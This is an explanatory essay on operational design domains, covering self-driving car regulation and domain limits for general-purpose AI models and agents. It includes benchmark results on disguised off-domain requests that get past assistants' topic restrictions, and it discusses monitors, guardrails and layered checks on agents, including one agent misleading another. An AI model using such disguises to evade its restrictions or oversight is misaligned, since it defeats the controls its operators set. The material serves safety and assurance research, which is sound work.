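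Regulators have not settled what should happen after a vehicle leaves its ODD under the new UN rules. A UK paper from September 2026 asks whether a feature should switch itself off after reaching a minimal risk condition, and sets out three options for what some vehicles should record after leaving their ODD. A proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would describe operation outside the ODD as a "failure to meet the ODD conditions" instead of a "violation". The new wording better fits a car caught in sudden rain, which may have done nothing wrong.

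### What a permit can bind

A permit can turn an assumption in a proof into a legal duty. If the proof for our restricted car assumes that it drives only on named motorways, the permit can forbid it to drive anywhere else. The company can lose its permit if the car leaves those motorways, so it has a strong reason to keep the car on them. The proof's other assumptions are harder to enforce this way.

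| Assumption in the proof | What the law can do | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The car stays on named motorways | Forbid other roads in the permit | Errors in the map or positioning |
| The road is dry | Forbid driving in rain | Rain that starts during a journey |
| Nobody walks on the road | Ban pedestrians through traffic law | People who leave a broken-down car |
| No vehicle ahead brakes harder than $B$ | Very little at present | The strongest brakes on the road |

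UN Regulation 13-H, on car brakes, requires a *minimum* deceleration of 6.43 m/s² in its basic test, but the proof by Selvaraj and colleagues relies on a *maximum* deceleration for the vehicle ahead. A manufacturer that fits better brakes improves its own car but makes that assumption less likely to hold.

Even when a law binds other people, they may disobey it. A pedestrian ban may justify expecting few pedestrians, and the maker can estimate how many there are. But the theorem holds only if there are none or the car can cope with those who appear. After a crash, a court may decide that the pedestrian or a wrong-way driver was at fault, but this affects who pays and does not make anyone safer.

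A government can also change the boundary while vehicles are on the road. Under a California law that applies from July 2026, emergency officials can send a company a message marking out an area, and the company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid that area. This deals with fires, crashes and police operations without anyone having to list them in the ODD. It only works if the cars can still move, so it might not help with vehicles already stuck at dead traffic lights, waiting for a remote agent.

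### Completeness and formal proof

None of the seven sets of rules requires a manufacturer to prove that its environment model is complete, which would be impossible. Regulators use weaker tests instead. The 2021 text of Regulation 157, reproduced by Lexploria, forbids the system from causing collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". Wrong-way driving is foreseeable because it happens every year, but a particular collision with a wrong-way driver may not be preventable. People could disagree in good faith about whether anyone should have foreseen a sequence of events like the one in the Cruise collision.

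The EU regulation divides traffic scenarios into three types. *Nominal* scenarios are foreseeable and uneventful, *critical* ones include unexpected conditions with an exceptionally low probability, and *failure* scenarios involve broken components. The manufacturer has to explain how it chose the scenarios. Guidance from the JRC, the Commission's research centre, includes an appendix on generating scenarios and covering them. Including unexpected conditions in the critical scenarios encourages engineers to consider more than ordinary traffic, but gives them no way to judge when they have considered enough.

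The UN draft also requires a manufacturer to show that its simulations are credible. A proposal from June 2026, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require it to document the scope and limitations of every simulation toolchain. Of all the requirements here, this comes closest to making manufacturers state what their environment models leave out. It can reveal that a simulator has no snow, for example, but only if the manufacturer knows about the limitation.

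The EU regulation defines unreasonable risk by comparison with manually driven vehicles in similar services and situations *within the ODD*. Its annex gives an indicative target of $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour of operation, though manufacturers may use a different measure if they justify it. By the rule of three from the previous section, showing this with 95 per cent confidence takes 30 million hours without a death, or 900 million miles at 30 miles an hour. At Waymo's late-2025 pace of two million miles a week, that would take almost nine years. In practice, manufacturers therefore have to rely on arguments about scenarios, simulations and less serious events. ETSC objected to letting manufacturers define the criteria for acceptable risk and wanted regulators to set the level.

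A safety case could include a formal proof, but the UN rules and the EU regulation do not require one or specify how much testing it could replace. A manufacturer would therefore have to persuade the authority of the proof's value each time.

Aviation has gone further with DO-333, a supplement to the software standard DO-178C that American and European regulators recognise. It sets out how developers can use formal methods for some of the evidence that would otherwise come from testing, and requires them to describe and justify the assumptions behind each formal analysis. A similar document for cars could require a manufacturer to attach evidence to every test on the *env* line of a model like that of Selvaraj and colleagues. This would expose weak assumptions but would not reveal any that had been left out of the model.

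Regulation 157 already contains something like an assume-guarantee contract. In its original text, the system must avoid a collision with a vehicle that cuts in from the next lane if the time to collision, when that vehicle enters the lane, is greater than

$$\frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2 \times 6} + 0.35 \text{ seconds},$$

where $v_{\text{rel}}$ is the closing speed in metres per second. The formula allows 0.35 seconds before braking takes effect, followed by braking at 6 m/s². At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the threshold is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 metres. There are two further assumptions: the other vehicle's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, and the vehicle keeps its forward speed.

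The formula gives engineers an exact claim to prove or test, but it leaves some situations out. A driver who cuts in and then brakes, perhaps to stage a crash for the insurance money, violates its assumption about forward speed. The specific guarantee then no longer applies, although the system still has a general duty to reduce the risk. The "reasonably foreseeable" wording covers such a driver more naturally, but engineers can't encode it in a theorem prover.

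### Driver assistance outside its designed conditions

Most cars that steer themselves today still require a human to watch the road. Regulators have disagreed for years about whether to confine these driver-assistance systems to the roads their makers designed them for.

In May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a lorry crossing a divided highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. Autopilot was meant for roads without cross traffic, but nothing prevented people from using it elsewhere. In 2017 the NTSB recommended that Tesla and five other manufacturers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. It also asked NHTSA to develop a way to verify that manufacturers had done so. In March 2019, another Tesla on Autopilot hit a crossing lorry in Delray Beach, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver.

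Tesla told the NTSB during the second investigation that ODD limits did not apply to driver assistance, because the driver decides where it is acceptable to use the system. SAE's taxonomy does give such systems a limited ODD, so Tesla was departing from standard usage. But its underlying argument deserves an answer, because a system with a human watching does not have to detect every crossing lorry, just as ordinary cruise control does not.

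In contract terms, Tesla replaced an assumption about the road with an assumption that the driver would be ready to intervene. There is poor evidence that drivers meet this assumption. In the Williston crash, the car had been on Autopilot for about 37 minutes, and the system had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. Hand contact is only a rough measure of attention, but 25 seconds of it is little sign that the driver was ready to intervene. Tesla could have checked the assumption about the road far more reliably with a map.

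A restriction by type of road would probably have prevented both of these crashes, but not the one in Mountain View, California, in March 2018, when a Tesla steered into a barrier on a freeway, the kind of road Autopilot was designed for. General Motors and Ford, among other manufacturers, limit hands-free driving to mapped highways, but Ford's system was in use in two fatal freeway crashes in early 2024. Restricting the road removes crossing traffic, but driver inattention requires a separate measure, such as a camera that tracks the driver's eyes.

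NHTSA has addressed the problem mainly through recalls. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States to add warnings and checks on the driver, although it disagreed with NHTSA's analysis. Four months later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether these changes were enough. It has not made the NTSB's recommendation a binding standard, and the proposed chapters of its new guidance cover automated driving systems rather than assisted driving. The UN rules of June 2026 do not cover assisted driving either. A separate UN regulation does, and its text on EUR-Lex states that defined operating boundaries limit both the availability of these systems and how much they can help. Under that regulation, drivers are expected to stay in control throughout, so they remain responsible for the car.

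### Widening an approved domain

Companies have good commercial reasons to ask for permission to operate on more roads. AFP's report cites an International Energy Agency forecast of between 700,000 and three million driverless taxis in 40 to 80 major cities by 2035. In 2025 there were 8,000 in more than two dozen cities in China and the United States. Even 700,000 taxis spread across 80 cities would average 8,750 per city, up from at most about 330 in 2025. According to Sidley, the US Department of Transportation has described its work on automated driving as part of a race with China.

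HORIBA MIRA (2023), a British vehicle engineering and testing company, concluded that the variety of roads made "go-anywhere" vehicle approvals impracticable for the foreseeable future. A company therefore has to widen its vehicle's operating domain in steps, and regulators have to decide which steps need a new approval.

Proposed UN guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), distinguishes between the ODD and the area where a company operates. If a new area lies within the existing ODD, the company may not need to change the ODD, provided it has considered the conditions there. If traffic laws or behaviour differ from those the ADS has been shown to handle, the company has to amend its safety case.

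The words "or behaviour" came from WMG, a research department at the University of Warwick. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) records WMG's objection that the earlier sentence was factually wrong, because an ODD does not define traffic behaviour. ISO's standard leaves this out on purpose. Suppose our restricted car is approved for dry motorways by day, and its maker wants to sell it in a country where drivers leave much smaller gaps. The ODD's attributes are the same in both countries, but other vehicles may cut in far more often. Without the amendment, the maker could have argued that nothing had changed.

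The guidance also affects how broadly a company writes its first application. Another proposal, described by GlobalAutoRegs, would require a revised or extended approval before a manufacturer sells or operates a system in a territory whose authority it had not notified. Within a territory, an ODD that lists road types already includes every road of those types, but one with a map boundary must be changed each time the area is extended. A company can avoid later applications by requesting a wide ODD at the start and limiting the service privately.

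In California, Waymo voluntarily took its cars off the freeways in May 2026, so it could return in June, apparently without having to apply for a wider operating domain. A regulator that wants to review such a return has to impose the restriction itself, as the DMV did in November.

Rules that the DMV proposed in 2025 would let it impose restrictions, such as limits on fleet size, area, speed or weather, instead of suspending a permit entirely. A limit on fleet size would address the shared queue for remote agents, which no ODD for a single car includes. The proposal would also require at least 50,000 miles of testing at each stage before a car could move to the next. Completing those miles without a particular kind of error would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the error happens less than once in about 16,700 miles. A fleet driving two million miles a week covers that distance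 in under an hour and a half.

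## Declaring a domain of use for a general-purpose model

The maker of a general-purpose AI model has no list of its uses comparable to the list of roads a company can give when it applies for a driving permit. One customer may use the model to write software and another to interpret a blood test. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023), of the security company Trail of Bits, argues that this makes the model's risks intractable to assess, because each use brings its own hazards and there are too many uses to go through. Khlaaf proposes declaring an ODD for AI systems in general, as carmakers do for automated driving, and assessing each intended use separately.

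She compares this with aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies a particular aircraft design against specific airworthiness requirements, and nobody certifies a "generic" vehicle for every purpose. By the same reasoning, a hospital that wants a model to sort its letters can assess that one use without waiting for somebody to evaluate the model on every possible task.

### Five categories for finding hazards

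Khlaaf's ODD has five categories, each with a list of entries that an organisation can extend:

| Category | What it covers | Sample entries |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The field in which people use the system | Human health, law, finance |
| Users and agents | People who use, build or oversee the system, or whose data it contains | End user, data labeller, human who corrects outputs |
| Vector | The part of the system through which harm can arise | Training data, source code, interface |
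| Protected characteristics | Groups that may suffer more of the harm | Race, age, disability |
| Assets | Things of value that a failure could affect | Data, computing power, staff |

Assessors choose an application, go through the combinations of entries and write down each hazard they find. One of Khlaaf's examples is a neural network that looks for skin cancer in images. The application is human health, the user is an end user, the vector is training data, the protected characteristic is race and the asset is data. The hazard is that the training images do not adequately represent some groups, so the network is more likely to miss a cancer on non-white skin.

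Khlaaf rates this hazard 2B. The number is the severity, from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor), and the letter is the likelihood, from A (frequent) to E (improbable). The developer then chooses a mitigation, such as adding images of darker skin, and rates the hazard again, repeating the process until no unacceptable risk remains.

A rating of 1B would also be defensible, because severity 1 includes death and an undetected skin cancer can kill. The letter is only illustrative, because Khlaaf leaves estimating likelihood outside the scope of her paper and calls it an open problem for AI systems.

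Most of the categories in Khlaaf's ODD describe who or what a failure could harm, whereas the ODD for our restricted car is meant to make the assumptions of a proof true. An entry such as "race" prompts an assessor to look for a hazard, but nobody could derive a limit from it, such as a minimum gap or a maximum speed. Khlaaf also thinks that formal verification does not transfer to machine-learned models, because their designers determine how a model learns but not what it learns. Her ODD therefore organises a search for hazards and does not supply the assumption $A$ of an assume-guarantee contract.

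The difference matters in the skin cancer example. A carmaker whose sensors fail in fog can exclude fog. If the developer excluded darker skin in the same way, the safety claim might become true, but many patients would lose access to the test. Recording race as a characteristic that the hazard affects suggests improving the training data instead.

Khlaaf lists 16 kinds of user or agent (counting each role for a human overseer separately), six broad vectors, 19 protected characteristics and seven assets, which gives 12,768 combinations for a single application. Choosing one of her 17 applications makes the work 17 times smaller, but assessors still have to judge which combinations are worth examining.

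### Who declares the purpose under EU law

The EU's AI Act also attaches duties to particular uses. A system is high-risk if its purpose is on a list that includes recruitment and credit scoring, or if it is part of certain regulated products, such as medical devices. The Act defines *intended purpose* as the use the provider intends, "including the specific context and conditions of use", as described in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. An intended purpose resembles an ODD, but the provider of a general-purpose chatbot has no specific context of use to describe.

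The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes one approach, in which the user defines a chatbot's intended purpose by deciding what to do with it, and may take on a provider's duties if that use is high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) put more responsibility on the company that supplies the system. If the company's materials present the system as broadly applicable and do not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, the intended purpose includes those uses. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them.

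Suppose a company sells an assistant "for any office task", and an employer uses it to rank job applicants. Under the draft, the company has supplied a high-risk system. If the company had clearly excluded recruitment in all its materials, the employer would have changed the intended purpose and could legally become the provider. A business can also become the provider by putting its own name on a high-risk system or by substantially modifying one.

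Under the Act, *reasonably foreseeable misuse* falls outside a system's intended purpose, but Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to assess the risks of such misuse also. This is stricter than an assume-guarantee contract, which guarantees nothing once its assumption fails. But a company that had convincingly excluded every high-risk use would not have this duty, even if some customers ignored the exclusion. The duty would then fall on those customers, who may know much less about the system.

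Most of this is not yet in force. The European Commission published the guidelines for consultation on 19 May 2026, and even a final version would not bind the courts. The high-risk duties are currently due to apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Providers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. One of these duties is to tell companies that build on a model about its capabilities and limits, according to Arab48's news report *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). A company needs this information to decide how narrow its own declared purpose should be.

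### Medical devices

Medical-device law has long relied on stated uses. In the EU and the United States, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis, and an approval covers the use the maker has stated. Approval to find signs of a stroke in brain scans does not cover finding tumours, even if the same neural network could do both.

Neither legal definition depends on the technology, so a generative model sold for diagnosis is a medical device. But a maker who states no medical purpose can often stay outside device law, even if people regularly ask its chatbot about their symptoms. A vague purpose can therefore reduce a maker's duties under device law, but it can increase them under the draft guidelines for the AI Act.

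Generative models also make it harder to keep a product within its stated use. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) gives the example of a clinical research platform's assistant that is meant to answer only questions about configuration and documentation. If a user asks for a diagnosis, even a correct answer could breach regulations or professional norms. The framework therefore requires developers to test whether their product refuses or redirects such requests.

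Regulators are still working out what evidence to ask for. The US Food and Drug Administration devoted the first meeting of its digital health advisory committee, in November 2024, to devices that use generative AI. In the EU, the duties for high-risk AI start in August 2028 for AI that serves as a safety component of a medical device, according to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*.

### Recognising a request outside the domain

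Subjects do not have exact boundaries the way motorways do. *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which proposes training language models on a single specialised domain, gives the example of a model for one method of analysing beams. It is unclear where that method ends and general structural mechanics begins, or what the model should do with a question that falls only partly within its domain. A request can also belong to two domains. For example, a question about whether someone can drive after taking a certain medicine concerns both health and traffic law.

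Users can also disguise their requests. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) measured how well language models handle such requests. They created 21 assistants, including one for a bank and one for scheduling medical appointments, by giving each model written instructions about what it could and could not answer. They then asked 3,351 exam questions outside every assistant's purpose. Another model rewrote each question to resemble a request that the assistant should accept, without changing what the question asked. The table gives results in English for five of the 26 models tested.

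| Model | Suitable requests accepted | Plain off-domain requests refused | Disguised off-domain requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |

These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The results still show that a high refusal rate for plain requests is poor evidence that a model will refuse disguised ones. Qwen-3 refused almost every plain off-domain question but answered more than 70 per cent of the same questions when they were disguised.

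Even a small failure rate matters if a user can keep trying. Claude Opus 4.1 answered 4.8 per cent of the disguised questions. If attempts were independent, a user would have an even chance of at least one success after 14 attempts. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it would take about 85. A car's fog monitor does not have this problem, because people do not repeatedly try to evade it.

In practice, the attempts may not be independent. In a separate experiment with a human resources assistant, Llama-3.3 refused 69 per cent of disguised questions at first, but only 3 per cent after it had answered one earlier in the conversation. A monitor that misses one exit from the domain may therefore be much more likely to miss the next.

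Adding a reminder to follow the original instructions after each request raised Llama-3.3's refusal rate for disguised questions from 4 to 85 per cent and barely affected suitable requests. The same reminder raised the refusal rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a smaller model than Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 37 to 94 per cent, but reduced its acceptance of suitable requests from 97 to 57 per cent. Developers, like the designers of a fog monitor, therefore have to balance missed exits from the domain against false alarms.

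The test leaves out the hardest requests to classify, because Lei and colleagues kept a suitable request only if three people all judged it to be inside the domain. This makes the scores reliable, but they show little about how models handle requests that partly overlap a domain. The off-domain questions were also harmless, so wrongly accepting one did not necessarily produce a dangerous answer. An assistant that can transfer money needs limits on its actions as well as its topics.

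Some developers use a separate program to recognise off-domain requests. *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (Zaera, Popa and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier that matches each request to a known purpose. A language model makes the final decision only if the classifier is uncertain, which saves computing time. The paper reports better results than earlier methods on key benchmarks, and the tests were partly on data from a dialogue system that handles tens of thousands of interactions a day.

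The method in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) needs only examples of suitable requests, which is useful because a developer cannot collect examples of every unsuitable one. (SAE stands for sparse autoencoder, a tool for finding interpretable features inside a neural network.) The paper warns that wrong refusals may be more common for some groups of users or topics, which a developer who checked only the overall rate could miss.

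### A proof about the topic of an answer

All these methods depend on tests, and a new kind of disguise could defeat them. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, instead prove a bound that holds for every possible prompt. Their system combines a capable general model with a small *guide model* trained only on text from the permitted domain.

Let $L(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the general model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $G(y)$ be the probability of the same answer under the guide model. The answer has $N$ tokens, which are words or parts of words. The system returns the answer only if

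$$\frac{L(y \mid x)}{G(y)} \le 2^{kN},$$

where the developer chooses $k$. Otherwise it generates another answer, and after $T$ failed attempts it declines to reply.

The chance of returning $y$ in any one attempt is at most $L(y \mid x)$, and the system accepts $y$ only if this is no more than $2^{kN} G(y)$. Over $T$ attempts, the probability $M(y \mid x)$ that the whole system returns $y$ therefore satisfies

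$$M(y \mid x) \le T \cdot 2^{kN} \cdot G(y) \quad \text{for every prompt } x.$$

The guide model never sees the prompt, so a user cannot raise this bound by rewording the request.

Suppose an answer has ten tokens, and the general model gives each a probability of 0.1. The guide model gives each token a probability of 0.05 if the answer is on topic and 0.01 if it is off topic. The ratio per token is 2 for the on-topic answer and 10 for the off-topic one. With $k = 2$, the limit per token is 4, so the system accepts the on-topic answer and rejects the off-topic one. With one attempt, no prompt can make the system return the off-topic answer with a probability above $2^{20} \times 0.01^{10}$, or about $10^{-14}$.

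In contract terms, this guarantee needs no assumption about the user. The prompt can be anything, because the developer restricts the system's answers instead of its surroundings. The braking proof, by contrast, holds only if no obstacle appears too close.

The restriction makes the system less useful. On a set of medical questions, the general model scored 73.4 per cent without the restriction, 66.7 per cent when the probability of each off-topic answer in a test set was bounded at $10^{-5}$, and 47.7 per cent when the bound was $10^{-10}$. Emde and colleagues suggest a bound of about $10^{-9}$ for a service that handles ten requests a second and can tolerate one off-topic answer a year.

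But the bound applies to each answer separately. If there were a million possible off-topic answers, each with a bound of $10^{-9}$, the guarantee would allow an off-topic answer once in every 1,000 requests, or once every 100 seconds. The actual rate could be far lower, but the certificate would not prove it. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can list all the forbidden answers, so they calculate the certificate for a finite sample.

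The proof also concerns an answer's topic, not its truth or safety. The guide model may be unable to tell a sentence from its opposite, so a medical assistant could stay on topic and still give dangerous advice. Because the guide model receives only the answer, it can also miss the context. A tax assistant can suitably reply "Once a year" when someone asks how often a tax report is due, but the system might give the same reply to someone who asks how often to shower.

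### Harms that belong to no single application

Assessing each application separately can miss harms that come from a model's general abilities. Suppose a bank, a school and a games company build assistants on the same model, and each carefully assesses its own. If the model can help people write malicious software, all three assessments might miss this, because none of the companies intends that use. But a user who gets past any assistant's restrictions, or anybody with direct access to the model, could exploit the ability. The model may also have a flaw that makes all three assistants fail on the same day, which could be much worse than three separate failures.

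Khlaaf would reply that safety engineers in other fields do not certify a product for every use, and that the same risk can have different causes and consequences in different applications. A false statement about a drug may be harmless in a quiz but fatal in a clinic. This is a good argument against a single certificate for every use, but it does not show that assessing applications is enough. A regulator could also require an assessment of the model.

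American aviation regulators issue type certificates for engines as well as for whole aircraft, so an engine has its own approval before an aircraft maker builds a design around it. An engine's certificate includes operating limits, such as a maximum temperature, but nobody can yet state comparable limits for the abilities of a general-purpose model.

The AI Act also has two levels. It regulates AI systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) explains. If a model may cause harm on a large scale, its provider has to evaluate it, test it for misuse, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, whatever products other companies build with it. A voluntary code of practice helps providers show that they comply. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026),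 providers that follow the code divide responsibility for these risks within the company into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance.

Testing a model for dangerous abilities doesn't require listing every application, but it can still miss an ability nobody thought to look for.

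## Enforcing a domain on an AI agent that acts

An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks by using software or machinery. If it strays outside its domain, it can spend money or move a robot's arm, while a chatbot that strays from its topic only produces unwanted text. But an agent's developer has more control over its surroundings than a carmaker, who can't choose the weather on a motorway. The developer can choose the agent's tools, and so can build part of its surroundings instead of predicting them.

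### Building the agent's surroundings

Suppose a company wants an agent to pay its suppliers. If the company gives the agent a web browser and the password to its bank account, it has to predict what the agent might do with them. It could instead give the agent a single tool that pays suppliers on an approved list, up to £500 at a time and 20 times a day, and have somebody check the payments every evening. Whatever the agent does, it can then pay out at most 20 × £500 = £10,000 between checks. If somebody checked only every five working days, the limit would be £50,000.

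This guarantee requires no assumptions about the language model, so it still holds if the model is replaced or a user tricks the agent. However, the payment software must enforce the limits correctly.

| Limit | In the example | What the company need not predict | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | The agent can only pay | What it might do with a browser | Whether an invoice is genuine |
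| Permissions | Approved suppliers, £500 each | Payments to strangers | An approved supplier who overcharges |
| Data | This month's invoices | Leaks of payroll records | False statements in an invoice |
| Time | 20 payments between evening checks | Losses that build up for weeks | Losses of up to £10,000 |

Most of what remains open concerns the suppliers, because the company did not build them.

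*Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) warns that prompts are not enforceable constraints, which would include a written instruction from the company never to pay more than £500. The paper describes an agent's autonomy along six dimensions: the actions it can take, the decisions it can commit to, its speed, how humans can override it, how strongly its actions affect later conditions, and how tight its guardrails are. Separating actions from commitments is useful here because the agent could prepare payments of any size and leave a human to approve those above £500.

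Limits on single actions can miss the combined effect of several. Twenty small payments in the morning can leave an agent unable to pay an electricity bill due that afternoon, even though each payment was within the rules. Some newer tools therefore check sequences of actions. In one of them, Agent-C, rules about the order of actions are expressed as logical formulas, and an SMT solver enforces them while the agent works. Agent-C reportedly achieved perfect compliance on test tasks in retail and air travel, though only with the rules its developers wrote.

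### Three layers of checks on a care robot

Limiting an agent's tools is not enough when the agent is a robot that moves among people. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking such an agent at three stages. In its example, a caregiver tells a robot to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 15:00, check on the residents' hydration and wellbeing, bring water if needed, and not disturb anyone during rest periods. A language model turns these instructions into a plan.

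The *user layer* checks the plan before the robot observes anything. It compares the plan with the instruction, the care home's rules and ethical constraints, and confirms that the caregiver has the authority to give the instruction. It would reject a plan that left out the water, or that sent the robot into a room during rest hours without permission or through a bathroom with its cameras on. It also passes on limits, such as a maximum speed and areas the robot must avoid.

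The *operational layer* uses sensor data to estimate the state of the world, $\hat{w}$, and checks whether it belongs to a certified set of states, $\mathcal{W}_{\text{ODD}}$. This is an ODD monitor, but Bensalem and colleagues extend the ODD to include rules about authority, privacy and social roles. In the example, staff are carrying out a clinical procedure in Room 15, so the layer blocks the robot's visit and notifies the caregiver. The corridor to Room 12 is dim, but it is within the ODD as long as the robot stays below a certain speed.

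The *functional layer* controls the movement itself. One of its methods is a *control barrier function*, which changes a command as little as possible to keep the robot in a safe set. Suppose the robot must stay at least 0.5 metres from a resident who is standing still. If $d$ is the distance between them, the controller could limit the robot's approach speed in metres per second to

$$v \le d - 0.5.$$

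At 1.5 metres the robot may approach at 1 m/s, and at 0.7 metres at only 0.2 m/s. It slows as it nears the 0.5-metre limit, so it never crosses it. But if the resident walks towards the robot, the distance can fall below 0.5 metres even though the robot obeys the formula. The proof then needs an assumption about how fast residents walk, and $\mathcal{W}_{\text{ODD}}$ would have to guarantee that this assumption holds.

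The layers form a chain of assume-guarantee contracts. The user layer guarantees that the plan is authorised, which the operational layer assumes. The operational layer guarantees that the robot is inside its ODD and below the speed limit, which the functional layer assumes when it guarantees no collisions. The functional layer also reports obstacles back up the chain, such as rearranged furniture in Room 18, so that the layers above can revise the plan.

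Being inside the ODD does not give the robot complete freedom. The operational layer also sets an *autonomy envelope*,

$$\mathcal{E}(\hat{w}) = (L, \Pi, H),$$

where $L$ is the level of autonomy, $\Pi$ the set of permitted actions and tools, and $H$ the longest time the robot may continue before a checkpoint. For instance, the robot might be allowed to enter rooms and work for 30 minutes while staff are nearby, but at night only to patrol the corridor and call for help, with a checkpoint every five minutes. When conditions get worse, the layer may only reduce the robot's freedom. The evening check in the payment example is a simple case of $H$.

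Bensalem and colleagues argue that an agent needs at least three separate stages because the relevant information arrives at different times. The instruction is available before the robot starts, the state of the corridor is available once the robot's sensors are running, and the robot's exact path is available only as it moves. They prove that a design with fewer stages either leaves one kind of safety uncertified or recreates the three stages inside a single component.

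That second possibility makes the claim weaker than it sounds, because a single program that runs all the checks in the right order also counts as having three stages. The proof also requires the user layer to finish its check before any observation. This is sensible when an action cannot be undone, but some permissions depend on what the robot finds. For example, the user layer can check the official rest hours, but not whether a resident has fallen asleep at another time. The argument for a separate functional layer is also weaker for an agent that only pays invoices, because it has no movement to control.

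### What the probabilities add up to

Each layer's guarantee holds only with some probability. Suppose it is 0.99 for all three. The chance that at least one guarantee fails cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances, so

$$P(\text{all three hold}) \ge 1 - (0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01) = 0.97.$$

This permits up to 30 expected failures in 1,000 tasks. If the layers always failed on the same tasks, there would be only 10. If they failed independently, there would be 29.7, so independence hardly improves on the worst case.

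A failure here means that a guarantee did not hold, whether or not anyone was injured. A robot that performs 20 independent tasks a day with a success rate of 97 per cent would get through only 54 per cent of days without a failure. To limit expected failures to one in 1,000 tasks, the three layers could each fail at most about once in 3,000 tasks.

The layers in this design check different things, so a good functional layer cannot make up for the user layer accepting a plan it should have rejected. Adding another necessary check lowers the bound unless that check never fails.

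Bensalem and colleagues illustrate the bound with probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92 for the three layers, which give 0.77, or up to 230 expected failures in 1,000 tasks. If worn sensors reduced the operational layer's probability to 0.75, the bound would fall to 0.62. Improving both other layers to 0.99 would then raise the bound only to 0.73.

They also calculate a higher figure by assuming that each layer filters out plans that would cause trouble later. Given that the user layer's guarantee holds, they put the operational layer's probability at 0.94, and given both, the functional layer's at 0.96. The result is

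$$0.95 \times 0.94 \times 0.96 = 0.857.$$

These numbers are illustrative and loosely based on published tests of other systems, so they do not describe any real robot. The paper's other exact formula gives 0.826, and the two results disagree because the invented inputs are inconsistent. A company would have to measure all the inputs on the same tasks.

### Open problems and objections

The first open problem is measuring these probabilities. By the rule of three, 300 tasks without a failure would show with 95 per cent confidence that a layer fails in fewer than 1 per cent of tasks, if the tasks are independent. But each step of a language model's work depends on the steps before it, and the same instruction can produce different plans. A company that replaces the model also has to estimate the probabilities again. Bensalem and colleagues list several statistical methods that deal with parts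 of this, but none that deals with all of it. They present their bounds as a target for certification, and nobody can yet use them as a certificate.

If several layers use the same language model, a single misinterpreted input could make them all fail. The bound still holds because it allows for any overlap between failures, but it may be so pessimistic that a safe system cannot pass.

They also want contracts that weaken gradually. An ordinary contract lapses completely even if a corridor is only slightly darker than the limit. In a *robust contract*, a small violation of the assumption would weaken the guarantee at most proportionally. Engineers can measure small differences in light or distance, but nobody has a suitable measure for instructions, because adding "do not" to "bring water" changes only a few characters but reverses the meaning.

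The design also covers only one agent at a time. If several agents exchange messages, one can mislead another without sending an openly malicious instruction. The user layer checks a plan against one human's wishes and does not certify what other agents claim. Bensalem and colleagues suggest adding a layer that traces every instruction back to a verified human.

Some developers would rather train a model to behave safely than surround it with checks. Bensalem and colleagues see the two approaches as complementary. They doubt that training can replace contracts, because a certifier needs explicit guarantees to examine, but they accept that the question is open. They defend using probabilities instead of proofs because neither language models nor sensors are predictable enough for a yes-or-no guarantee about a whole system. They agree that such a guarantee is preferable where achievable, and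 it can be achievable for the part that a developer has built, as the payment limit shows.

The checks also take time, so the design suits agents that plan over longer periods than the checks require. A more serious objection is that a layer could meet its safety guarantee by blocking every action. Bensalem and colleagues include no measure of usefulness in their contracts, but they point to VeriGuard, a system that stopped nearly all attacks in tests without greatly reducing the number of tasks completed. This suggests that developers can manage the conflict between safety and usefulness in some cases.

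### World models and the Safeguarded AI programme

Someone still has to certify the states in $\mathcal{W}_{\text{ODD}}$, which requires predicting the effects of the agent's actions in them. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes giving AI systems a quantitative safety guarantee based on three components. A *world model* describes how the surroundings behave, a *safety specification* defines what must not happen, and a *verifier* shows that the system satisfies the specification according to the world model. This resembles the procedure Seshia and colleagues describe, but applies to AI in general.

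The world model should include every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, overestimate the range of effects. It can leave out everything else. A model of a power grid, for example, must include electricity demand but can ignore what people are cooking.

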